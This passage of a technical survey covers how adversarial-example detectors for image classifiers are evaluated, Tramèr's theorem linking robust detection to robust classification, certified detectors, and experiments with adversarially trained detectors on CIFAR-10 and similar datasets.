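| USAD (both) | Oblivious | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Informed | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

These figures are much better than those of any single-input detector above against an informed attacker. The attacker can hide the spread across a batch fairly easily, but has more trouble making each image respond to noise as a clean one would.

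The attack was weak by the standards of Tramèr and colleagues, though. It used only five steps and had no weight between its two terms, so nobody tested putting more emphasis on evading the detector. Oddly, the combination also did much better than either part, even though attackers could suppress each part separately. Perhaps the two are hard to suppress together, or perhaps five steps were too few.

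In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran an informed version of the Carlini–Wagner attack for 200 steps per image, and USAD flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50. The longer search may not explain the whole drop, because the changes to the images were also much smaller than in the first experiment, with an average L2 length of 0.072. Under the same attack, a recent detector that judges images one at a time caught nothing. A batch test can therefore detect some attacks that a single-image detector misses, but its power against a determined attacker is unknown.

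All of these batches consisted entirely of attacks. An attacker who needs only one success can send one altered image among ordinary traffic, and then USAD is of little use. With oblivious PGD at a budget of 8 and 100 reference images, it flagged the following shares of batches:

| Share of queries that are attacks | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
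| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

One attack in a batch of 50 produces an alarm 5% of the time, which is the false alarm rate the test allows. Larger batches help only up to a point. Zhou and colleagues show that the test needs

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\eta^2\Delta^2 \;\gtrsim\; \log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\beta}$$

where $n$ is the number of reference images, $m$ the number of queries, $\eta$ the share of attacks among them, $\Delta$ the size of the difference between attacked and clean images, $\alpha$ the false alarm rate and $\beta$ the accepted rate of misses. Halving the share of attacks means that the first factor must be four times as large. But with 100 reference images that factor can never exceed 100, however many queries arrive.

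The false alarm guarantee also requires that the clean data not change, because the test detects any change in the data, intentional or not. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean images collected to resemble CIFAR-10, the two component statistics flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of harmless batches.

USAD's test cannot be computed for a single input because it uses the spread across a batch, which is an average over pairs. When the test flags a batch, USAD can rank the queries by how much each contributed, but the guarantees do not cover the ranking. Zhou and colleagues therefore present USAD as a monitor that triggers other defences. They leave the decision about each image to a single-input detector, a type that caught nothing in their own 200-step attack.

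## What theory says a robust detector would imply

Attack studies test detectors one at a time, so they can't rule out that a new detector will be robust. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a theorem about all detectors that judge each input on its own. It shows how to turn a detector that withstands attacks at a distance of $\epsilon$ into a classifier that withstands attacks at $\epsilon/2$ without rejecting any inputs. The classifier makes no more errors than the detector, but it has to run an impractically long search whenever the detector would have rejected the input. Robust classification has proved hard over years of slow progress, so the theorem is a reason to expect robust detection to be nearly as hard.

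### Counting errors when a system may reject

Tramèr treats the classifier and the detector as a single system $f$, which outputs either a class or the rejection symbol $\bot$. The system fails on a clean image $x$ with label $y$ if it rejects or misclassifies $x$ itself, or if it accepts some altered image $\hat{x}$ within the budget and gives it a wrong label. The robust error with rejection is the share of images on which it fails:

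$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{rej}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right]$$

If a system misclassifies 5 of 100 clean images and rejects another 4, and an attacker can make it accept a wrong label for 21 of the rest, its error is 30%. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error but rejecting an altered one does not, so a system cannot get a good score by rejecting everything. Stutz and colleagues instead leave out any image for which the system rejects every version.

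For a classifier that cannot reject inputs, the robust error is the share of images with at least one version within the perturbation budget that the classifier mislabels.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's classifier handles an input $\hat{x}$ as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.
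3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, take a clean image $x$ on which the detector does not fail at distance $\epsilon$. An attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ and submits the result, $\hat{x}$. Now picture a large ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ and a small ball of radius $\epsilon/2$ around $\hat{x}$. For any image $x'$ in the small ball, the triangle inequality gives

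$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so the small ball lies entirely inside the large one. The detector either rejects or correctly labels everything in the large ball, which means that the search cannot return a wrong label. It cannot come up empty either, because $x$ itself is in the small ball and the detector accepts it. The classifier therefore gets $\hat{x}$ right. It can fail at $\epsilon/2$ only on images where the detector already fails at $\epsilon$, so its robust error is no higher.

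If the detector's budget is 8 on the 0–255 scale and a pixel's clean value is 120, an attacker facing the new classifier may raise the pixel to 124. The search then covers values from 120 to 128, which include the original value and are all within 8 of it.

The theorem holds even for a detector that rejects almost everything. If a detector accepted only clean images, its only robust errors would be its mistakes on clean images, and the search would recover the original from any slightly altered copy.

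Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If one or two bits flip, the receiver sees a string that is neither and detects the error. If only one bit flips, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearest valid string, so 010 becomes 000. Clean images correspond to the valid strings, and the search for a nearby accepted image corresponds to the correction. But the receiver has only two strings to compare, while the classifier must search a 3,072-dimensional space.

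If a lower limit on error under attack holds for all classifiers, however much computation they use, it also holds for detectors at twice the perturbation budget. Tramèr applies this to an earlier proof that, on some tasks, high accuracy on clean data rules out high accuracy under attack. His paper states the result for detectors at half the budget, but the theorem supports it only at twice the budget. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) extends the argument to detectors of inputs unlike the training data, for anyone who also has the labels.

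### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse construction starts with a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$. The new detector rejects an input if the classifier gives any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it a different label. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by $\epsilon$ and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. Then every image within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image has that wrong label, including the midpoint between it and $x$. But the midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier was not robust on $x$. Such a midpoint always exists under L-infinity and L2.

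Building a detector from a classifier this way lowers accuracy on clean images. The detector accepts a clean image only if the classifier gives the same label to every image around it, so the detector's accuracy on clean images equals the classifier's accuracy under attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier gets 93.7% of clean images right and 73.7% under attack at 8/255. The detector built from it would score 73.7% at 16/255, but also only 73.7% on clean images.

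Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, argue that rejecting an altered image should count against a detector. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, for example, may need a human to step in. On MNIST, a detector by Stutz and colleagues reached 75.5% accuracy with rejection at a perturbation budget of 0.4, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Yet for 99.3% of test images, it rejected at least one version altered by no more than 0.02.

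Chen and colleagues therefore count rejection as an error when the change is smaller than $\alpha\epsilon$, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They consider a detector that rejects every input within $\delta\epsilon$ of the classifier's decision boundary, and prove for two-class problems that its error at $\epsilon$ is at most the classifier's robust error at

$$\epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha + \delta)\,\epsilon,\; (1 - \delta)\,\epsilon\}$$

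With $\alpha = 0$ and $\delta = 1/2$, this gives $\epsilon/2$, as in Tramèr's construction. If rejections of changes up to half the budget count as errors, the best choice is $\delta = 1/4$, which gives $\tfrac{3}{4}\epsilon$. The detector then handles attacks a third larger than the classifier can, instead of twice as large. At $\alpha = 1$ the advantage disappears. For some data distributions no detector can do better than this bound, so the benefit of rejection depends heavily on how rejections are penalized.

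They also built a practical version, which replaces the exhaustive search for nearby disagreement with ten steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, they searched a radius of only about 1.4 on the 0–255 scale so that the system would reject no more than about 5% of the clean images it classified correctly. Rejecting an altered image did not count as an error. Under attacks designed against it, the system had an error of 42.9% at 8/255, compared with 50.0% for the same kind of adversarially trained classifier when it rejected low-confidence inputs instead. At 16/255, most attacks succeeded against both, with errors of 78.1% and 84.9%.

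### Checking whether a claim is plausible

Papers on detectors rarely report the robust error with rejection, but Tramèr bounds it using figures that many of them do report:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{rej}} \le \text{false alarm rate} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{ordinary error rate}$$

For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19% of informed attacks at an L2 distance of 4, with a false alarm rate of up to 20% and a classifier that got 5% of clean images wrong. These error rates sum to 44%, so the claimed accuracy with rejection is at least 56%. It may be higher, because the sum counts some images twice, such as those the system both misclassifies and rejects. By the theorem, this claim implies that a classifier with 56% accuracy at an L2 distance of 2 exists, but the best one known had 10% accuracy.

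In 2019, Miller and colleagues claimed results for a detector that amount to 75% accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Either they had unknowingly made a great advance in robust classification, or the attacks they used to test the detector were too weak.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, including those of Feinman and colleagues, Roth and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2018), Li and colleagues (2019), and Ma and Liu (2019). The table shows these papers' claims for CIFAR-10 alongside the accuracy of a leading 2021 classifier under attack at half the distance.

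| Detector | Claimed budget | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Classifier's accuracy at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Ma and Liu | L-infinity, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Lee and colleagues | L-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
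| Li and colleagues | L-infinity, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| Roth and colleagues | L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the state of the art, most by a wide margin. None of the papers mentioned this. Most had tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and Tramèr read those results as claims about the worst case. Some had tried informed attacks, but these were probably too weak. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues let the attacker change an image by an L2 distance of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker can usually replace the image with one of a different digit within that limit, yet they reported that their detector missed at most 5% of attacks.

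Roth and colleagues' detector passed the check because its claimed 66% was below the 79% that a known classifier had already reached at half the distance. But an informed attack later reduced its detection rate to zero. The check can identify suspicious claims, but a claim that passes may still be wrong.

### Certified detectors

Certified defences provide a better test of the theorem, because weak attacks can't inflate their results. For each test image, the defender tries to prove that no change within the budget succeeds, and only images with a proof count as robust.

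Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, describe one way to do this, interval bound propagation. It starts from the range of values each pixel can take and calculates a range for each unit of the network, layer by layer. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, another lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and a unit computes the first minus twice the second, its output lies between −0.4 and 0.2. The method treats the units of a layer as if they could all take their extreme values at once, so the ranges become too wide as they pass through the network. The proof may therefore fail even for an image on which no attack can succeed.

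A certified detector has an extra output class, "abstain". The proof succeeds if, for every allowed change and every wrong class $k$, either the true class $y$ or the abstain class $a$ has at least as high a score as $k$:

$$\min_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \max\left(z_y(\hat{x}) - z_k(\hat{x}),\; z_a(\hat{x}) - z_k(\hat{x})\right) \ge 0$$

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter trained a detector of this kind in 2021. Tramèr compared its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of a leading certified classifier:

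| | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified classifier | 39% | 33% | |
| Certified detector | | 37% | 32% |

The detector's accuracy at each budget is within two points of the classifier's accuracy at half that budget, as we would expect from the theorem. When both face a budget of 8/255, the option to reject adds only four points of accuracy. The match is less conclusive than it looks because extra computation can produce better certificates. With unlimited time, a defender could certify any truly robust classifier by checking every image within the budget. A certified detector that did much better than these classifiers would therefore have been less surprising than an uncertified detector that did so.

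Later work has improved certified detectors somewhat. Baharlouei and colleagues used several abstain classes, because a single class may not capture every kind of attack. With ten classes and no other change, the network assigned nearly all attacks to a few of them and did worse than with one. After they added a training penalty for leaving classes unused, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was more than 5% higher than with a single abstain class.

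### Where the theorem stops

The theorem does not provide a usable classifier, because the classifier has to search for an accepted image, and nobody can reliably solve that optimisation problem for a neural network. A remarkable claim about a detector could still be believable if very slow classifiers can be far more robust than practical ones. Tramèr doubts that they can, because the main obstacle seems to be a lack of data. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images, so the difficulty is in generalising to new ones. The theorem's classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and it uses its extra computation only when classifying an image.

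Extra computation after seeing the input can help in principle. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed a task on which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does this can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model. The task is artificial and, unlike image classification, has many valid answers for each input. They note, however, that Croce and colleagues (2022) tested defences that do extra computation on each input and found that none improved on fixed models under informed attack.

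Gluch and colleagues also prove that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's computing power, or a defence that withstands every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's. Tramèr's theorem does not apply in their setting, where attackers may submit any input and a defence only has to flag attacks at a different rate from natural inputs. The theorem also does not cover the batch test of Zhou and colleagues, because that test makes no decision about a single image.

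The proof also needs a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, and some realistic attacks have none. For example, an attacker who sticks a small patch on an object can change the pixels in one connected area as much as they like. If the attacker covers the top left corner of an image and the search then changes the bottom right corner, the result differs from the original in two separate places. No single small patch could have produced it, so a detector that withstands small patches may still accept it with a wrong label. The proof therefore doesn't apply to patch attacks.

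The theorem still allows detectors an advantage within its scope. The 2021 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% accuracy under attack at 4/255, while the same paper's best network trained without extra photographs had about 65% at 8/255. The option to reject inputs could therefore, in principle, have raised accuracy under attack at 8/255 by about 14 points, while lowering clean accuracy.

### How fast robust classification has improved

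Adversarial training produced the best robust classifiers, and it may work for detectors too; the theorem does not rule this out. But a detector trained this way should improve about as slowly as those classifiers have. This should hold even if the defender trains only the detector and leaves the original classifier unchanged, because a robust detector combined with that classifier would yield a robust classifier.

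RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It lowers a score when a stronger attack is known. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network trained with the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues gets 44.0%. The best result rose to 59.5% in 2019, 65.9% in 2020, 66.6% in 2021, 71.1% in 2023 and 73.7% in 2024. The 2024 network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, used 300 million synthetic images in training, which fits the view that data are the main constraint. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first in RobustBench's ranking.

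In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) instead names MeanSparse, a modification of the same network, as the most robust, with a score of 75.3% under AutoAttack alone. A stronger attack reduces that score to 73.1%, which puts it behind the original network. Bunzel also finds that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers average 93.7% accuracy on clean images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier.

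By the theorem, reporting more than 73.7% accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 implies a classifier that would beat the current record at 8/255. The claims of Lee and colleagues (81% at 20/255) and Li and colleagues (80% at 26/255) would still exceed that threshold.

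## Experiments that adversarially train a separate detector

Tramèr's theorem suggests that training a detector against informed attacks can work, but only about as well as adversarial training works for classifiers. Researchers have trained such detectors since 2017. In each experiment, an informed attacker could easily evade the detector before this training, but afterward it reportedly caught many or most of the attacks tried. However, many of those attacks were weak, and other researchers later defeated one prominent detector. Against attacks at the training budget, one carefully tested detector did about as well as an ordinary adversarially trained classifier that rejects inputs when its confidence is low.

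### Training on attacks computed against the current detector

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to the middle of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The detector takes the classifier's inner features as input and outputs a probability that the classifier's input is an attack. They first trained the classifier to 91.3% accuracy, then kept it fixed.

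Their joint attack takes small steps that combine two gradients:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\left[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{cls}}) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{det}})\right]\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss on the true label and $L_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial", so raising both makes the image more likely to be misclassified and to escape detection. The weight $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.3 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.25, as in Metzen and colleagues' experiments, a pixel goes up by 0.25 when both gradients are positive. When the classifier's gradient is positive and the detector's is negative, the pixel goes up by 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.1.

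Their method, dynamic adversary training, recomputed the attacks for every batch against the current detector. They altered each image with probability one half and drew $\sigma$ at random each time, so the detector trained against attackers with different priorities. They worried that the detector might lose its ability to detect old attacks as it adapted to new ones, but training converged without much tuning.

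The detectors were tested on clean images and successful attacks, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. A detector trained only on attacks against the classifier fell close to 50% when $\sigma$ was 0.3 or 0.4. The same attacks cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. The dynamically trained detector stayed above 70% at all values of $\sigma$ tested.

This was an encouraging start, but the test was easy. The perturbation budget was 1 on the 0–255 scale, an eighth of the usual one. The attack also uses only the sign of each gradient. When the classifier's and detector's gradients have opposite signs at a pixel and $\sigma$ is below 0.5, the attack always follows the classifier's gradient, even if the pixel barely affects the classifier and strongly affects the detector. An attack that used the sizes of the gradients could balance the two better. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack when they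 broke the ordinary version of this detector.

Metzen and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. Training may have reduced the number of images that fool both networks, or it may have left such images in irregular places where gradient descent rarely finds them. The second would be gradient masking. Attacks that do not use the detector's gradients can help distinguish the two explanations. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only a model's outputs can match or beat gradient attacks when a defence masks its gradients.

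### Later detectors and the attacks used to test them

In *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) applied dynamic training to a detector that compares the input image with a generated one. Their classifier matches parts of an image to a set of learned prototypes, and an image generator makes a picture of each prototype. If the classifier mistakes a 4 for a 9, the picture for the most active prototype should show a 9. A second network compares that picture with the input and rejects the input if the two seem to belong to different classes.

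Their informed attack first changes the image until the classifier activates a prototype of the wrong class, then changes it further until the second network extracts similar features from the image and the prototype's picture. With the Carlini–Wagner method, the attack evaded the original detector every time on both MNIST and FashionMNIST. After dynamic training, it succeeded 8.0% of the time on MNIST and 27.2% of the time on FashionMNIST.

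The test used 1,000 images from each data set and left out CIFAR-10, which is harder. The attack's second stage penalises moving far from the image found in the first stage, but has no term that keeps the classifier fooled. A joint attack would try to fool both the classifier and the detector throughout, and might succeed more often.

The detector in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (Sterneck, Moitra and Panda, 2021) takes its input from the layer whose activations change most under attack. Unusually, the informed attacker alters the image and then also alters the activations directly, just before they reach the detector. Someone who can only submit images cannot do this, and the altered activations may not correspond to any image, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker limited to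 images.

On CIFAR-10, these attacks brought the AUC close to zero for detectors trained on ordinary attacks with a small budget. After dynamic training with the same small budget, the AUC was at least 97% for one classifier and at least 80% for another. Training with a much larger budget worked badly. One detector trained that way had an AUC of zero against the two weakest attacks, although it detected the strongest ones perfectly.

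Sterneck and colleagues conclude that defenders should consider training on weaker attacks because, they suggest, a detector trained on large changes learns to treat small ones as clean. But an attacker with a large budget can still make small changes, so a well-designed attack never does worse when its budget grows. The study's untrained detectors missed nearly all the attacks with a budget of 0.125 and caught nearly all those with a budget of 8, which means the larger-budget attacks were bad at finding changes that evade detection. During training, those attacks failed to produce the small changes that would have evaded the detector, so it never learned to catch them.

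This also resolves an apparent conflict with Tramèr and colleagues, who advise defenders to train on strong attacks. They call an attack weak if it often misses adversarial examples that exist within its budget, so an attack can be strong or weak whether its budget is small or large.

*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (Joe, Hamm and colleagues, 2020) reports the most thorough test among these studies. It uses one network to classify images and detect adversarial ones. The network maps each image to a point, assigns the class with the nearest centre, and rejects the image if that centre is too far away. The attacker's only goal is therefore to bring the point close enough to the centre of a wrong class.

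Each round of training has two steps:

1. Attack the current network with 20 steps of PGD, at an L-infinity budget of 0.03 on a 0–1 scale, or about 8 on the 0–255 scale.
2. If the attack lands inside the acceptance region of a wrong class, train the network to move that image to a separate "adversarial" centre. If it does not, train the network to give the image its original label.

The second rule is ordinary adversarial training, and the first adds a category for successful attacks. Joe and colleagues tested the result with 1,000 steps of PGD, trying several step sizes and keeping the worst result for the defender. Attacks that do not use the network's gradients did no better than PGD, which is evidence against gradient masking.

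They compared their detector with two adversarially trained classifiers, one trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues and the other with a later variant called TRADES. They turned these classifiers into detectors by rejecting images whose highest class probability was low. All the systems had a false alarm rate of 1%. The table shows the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 images that were correctly classified and accepted. Targeted attacks aim for a particular wrong class, and untargeted attacks aim for any wrong class.

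| Attack | Separate adversarial centre | Same network without that centre | Mądry's method | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.03, targeted | 19% | 28% | 15% | 11% |
| L-infinity 0.03, untargeted | 40% | 55% | 44% | 40% |
| L-infinity 0.06, untargeted | 61% | 89% | 80% | 82% |
| L2 1.0, untargeted | 48% | 60% | 67% | 74% |
| L1 50 (sum of all changes), untargeted | 72% | 94% | 98% | 99% |

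An ordinary classifier with the same confidence rule failed almost every time. Adversarial training clearly helped, and the separate centre helped further. But at the perturbation size used in training, the specialised detector did no better than TRADES, which was not designed as a detector. It did better than TRADES with larger perturbations and other norms, where all the systems performed poorly.

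Under untargeted attack at the trained budget, the new detector had a low attack success rate at the strict threshold, but it separated attacks from clean images less well overall than the two adversarially trained classifiers. Its average AUC was 69%, compared with 89% and 91% for the classifiers.

### Asymmetrical adversarial training and its defeat

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained a separate detector for each class. If the classifier calls an image a dog, the system asks the dog detector whether it is a genuine dog. Each detector $h_k$ learns from unaltered images of its own class and attacked images of all the others:

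$$\min_{\theta_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(h_k(x+\delta), 0)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\left[L(h_k(x), 1)\right]$$

The label 1 means a genuine member of class $k$, and 0 means anything else. The training is asymmetrical because only images from outside the class are attacked.

The classifier does not appear in this objective, so the detector trains against every perturbation that might pass it, including those that would not fool the classifier. A successful attack on the whole system must make the classifier choose class $k$ and pass detector $k$. In principle, the detector's training is therefore a stricter test than a joint attack, and Yin and colleagues said their method guarantees performance against attackers with a limited budget. But the guarantee depends on PGD finding the worst perturbation, and they had no proof that it does.

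On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, the ten detectors had AUCs between 79% and 96% under attack. Increasing the attack from 40 steps to 500 lowered the first detector's AUC only from 92.3% to 92.0%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, an attacker needed an average L2 distortion of 1.5 to evade the system, compared with 1.1 for the dropout detector in Carlini and Wagner's study. On MNIST, the distortion rose from 3.68 to 5.65. Yin and colleagues cautioned that these distances were imprecise. They also chose their CIFAR-10 detectors by test-set performance, which favours the defence.

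They had also tried to break the system themselves, with an attack on the classifier, an attack on the detectors and two kinds of joint attack. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced its accuracy substantially below the original claims, as they did for twelve other defences. The inventors of twelve of these thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group did not reply.

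Several features of the original tests help explain how such a result is possible. One is that they measured the AUC of single detectors, which is a poor guide to the performance of the whole system. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can choose among nine detectors and needs to fool only one, provided the classifier also assigns the matching label. Suppose that each detector, at its threshold, misses 10% of the attacks aimed at it. If the misses were independent, at least one of the nine would miss on $1 - 0.9^9$, or 61%, of images. Real misses overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 10%.

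The more effective of their two joint attacks also had a flawed objective. It first changed the image until the classifier got it wrong, then raised the highest output among all the detectors for wrong classes. Suppose the classifier now labels a cat as a dog, but the deer detector has the highest output. The attack keeps raising the deer detector's output, but the system uses only the dog detector and still rejects the image. A better objective value may therefore bring the attacker no closer to success. The attacker can avoid this by choosing one wrong class at the start and changing the image so that the classifier predicts that class and the detector for that class accepts it. Tramèr and colleagues warn about such inconsistent objectives in general, and note that a targeted attack is sometimes easier to formulate.

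Yin and colleagues found that the training attack could also be too weak. They trained two detectors at a budget of 2, using ten-step attacks with different step sizes, and then attacked each detector with 40 much smaller steps.

| Step size in training | AUC under 10 steps of 0.5 | AUC under 40 steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| 1.0 | 99.7% | 88.5% |

The detector trained with larger steps looked better until the attacker used smaller ones. During training, it learned to separate attacked from clean images perfectly in under a hundred updates, but it got worse at recognising unaltered test images. Yin and colleagues think the large steps produced images close to noise, which were easy to recognise and did little to prepare the detector for better attacks. They chose a step small enough to avoid this particular failure. Still, the example shows that a detector can adapt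 to the attacks one search procedure produces, and a defender who tests it with a similar procedure may not notice.

Tramèr and colleagues set out to show that the original tests of the techniques they defeated had overstated robustness, and they allow that some versions of those techniques may improve it. Their attack therefore undermines the reported performance of asymmetrical training, but it does not prove that the training had no effect.

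Even Yin and colleagues' results suggested a limited benefit. They also used the ten detectors without the classifier, giving each image the class whose detector had the highest output. On CIFAR-10, this method made about as many errors under attack as the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which was wrong on 53% of images at a budget of 8. It was also about ten times slower than that classifier because it ran ten networks. Training at that budget had not converged after 20,000 updates, and the detectors did noticeably better under attack on training images than on new ones. Tramèr's view that robust classification is limited mainly by a lack of data may therefore also apply to detectors.

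### A second model that checks the first

In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far reported an experiment that isolates the effect of detector-aware training more clearly than the earlier ones. Their system leaves an ordinary classifier unchanged and trains a second model, the verifier, to judge its answers. The suspicion score is

$$s(x) = 1 - p_g(\hat y \mid x)$$

where $\hat y$ is the classifier's answer and $p_g$ is the probability that the verifier gives to that answer. If the classifier says "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.2. If the verifier gives "dog" only 0.05, the score is 0.95 and the system will probably reject the image. This is an uncertainty score, but it comes from a different network from the one that classifies the image.

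For each training image with true label $y$, the defender picks a wrong class $r$ and looks for a perturbed image $u$ that minimises

$$\ell(f(u), r) - \lambda_v\,\ell(g(u), y) + \lambda_s\,G(u, r)$$

The first term pushes the classifier $f$ toward predicting $r$, the second pushes the verifier $g$ away from the true label, and the third makes the classifier's inner activations resemble those of real images of class $r$, using patterns that Vashagh and Razavi-Far call signatures. The search takes seven PGD steps of size 2 within an L-infinity budget of 8. The verifier then learns to give the attacked image its true label. It also trains on clean images, with a distillation term that keeps its outputs on them close to the classifier's.

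The second term does not quite match the rejection rule. For example, if an attack is turning a cat into a dog, the term is satisfied when the verifier classifies the image as a deer. But the system would reject that image, because the verifier gives "dog" a low probability. The system may therefore already catch some of the training attacks. A training attack that directly targets the verifier's probability for the wrong class might produce a better detector.

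Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested with targeted attacks designed against both models. In each run, they kept 1,000 attacks that had fooled the classifier, with equal numbers for each target class. They repeated the main experiments with three random seeds. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes). PGD ran for 80 steps at the same budget as in training. The L2 attack, in the style of Carlini and Wagner, ran for 160 steps with a limit of 3.0 and was not used in training.

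| Data | Attack | AUC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, L-infinity | 79.1% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| SVHN | PGD, L-infinity | 80.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| STL-10 | PGD, L-infinity | 79.9% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 64.5% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | L2 | 71.5% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | L2 | 87.9% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

The last two columns do not add up to 100%, probably because the bypass rate uses the system's separate thresholds for each class, which give an actual false alarm rate slightly above 5%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the system caught only 21.5% of the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10.

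Fixed scores did far worse when attackers targeted them directly. On CIFAR-10, the top probability, an energy score computed from all the raw outputs, and two scores based on internal features had AUCs of about 3% or less. The feature scores had AUCs of up to 37% on the other data sets, but attackers still evaded them nearly every time.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed one part of the method at a time to find what caused the improvement. Without adversarial training of the verifier, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% to 1% and the bypass rate rose from 54% to nearly 100%. Adding a second model without this training gave no protection, because the attacker could fool both models at once. This is the clearest evidence that detector-aware training can make a large difference with the rest of the design unchanged.

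Removing distillation hardly changed the AUC but lowered the verifier's accuracy on clean images. Removing the signatures improved detection. On CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 79.1% to 83.2% and the bypass rate fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. Removing them also improved detection on SVHN and with a different network architecture, although the signatures helped the verifier's clean accuracy. The signatures may hurt detection because they make the training attack optimize an extra objective that an attacker does not need, which weakens it on the two necessary ones.

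### How far the result can be trusted

Two other L-infinity attacks gave almost the same results as PGD, with all three AUCs within 0.1 points of each other on CIFAR-10. One, APGD, adjusts its step size automatically, and the other uses PGD to refine images found by AutoAttack. The similar results make it less likely that the verifier has merely adapted to one step size, as one of Yin and colleagues' detectors had. But all three attacks follow gradients through the same two models, so they cannot rule out gradient masking. An attack that used only the models' outputs would help check for it.

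The L2 attack on CIFAR-10 was larger than the attacks used in training, so the results there may not be due only to a failure to generalise from one norm to another. On images of this size, the L-infinity budget used in training allows an L2 length of at most 1.74, and the L2 attack's limit of 3.0 is 1.7 times that. STL-10 images have 96 pixels on each side, so the same budget allows a length of about 5.2. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the images at full size, the L2 attack on STL-10 was smaller than the largest changes allowed in training, and there the system did better against it than against PGD. The size of the change may matter at least as much as the norm. An L2 test at 1.74 or below on CIFAR-10 would help to separate the effects of size and norm.

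The AUC for the L2 attack on CIFAR-10 is well above chance, although the system caught almost none of those attacks. Most of them evidently scored as more suspicious than a typical clean image but still fell below the detection threshold.

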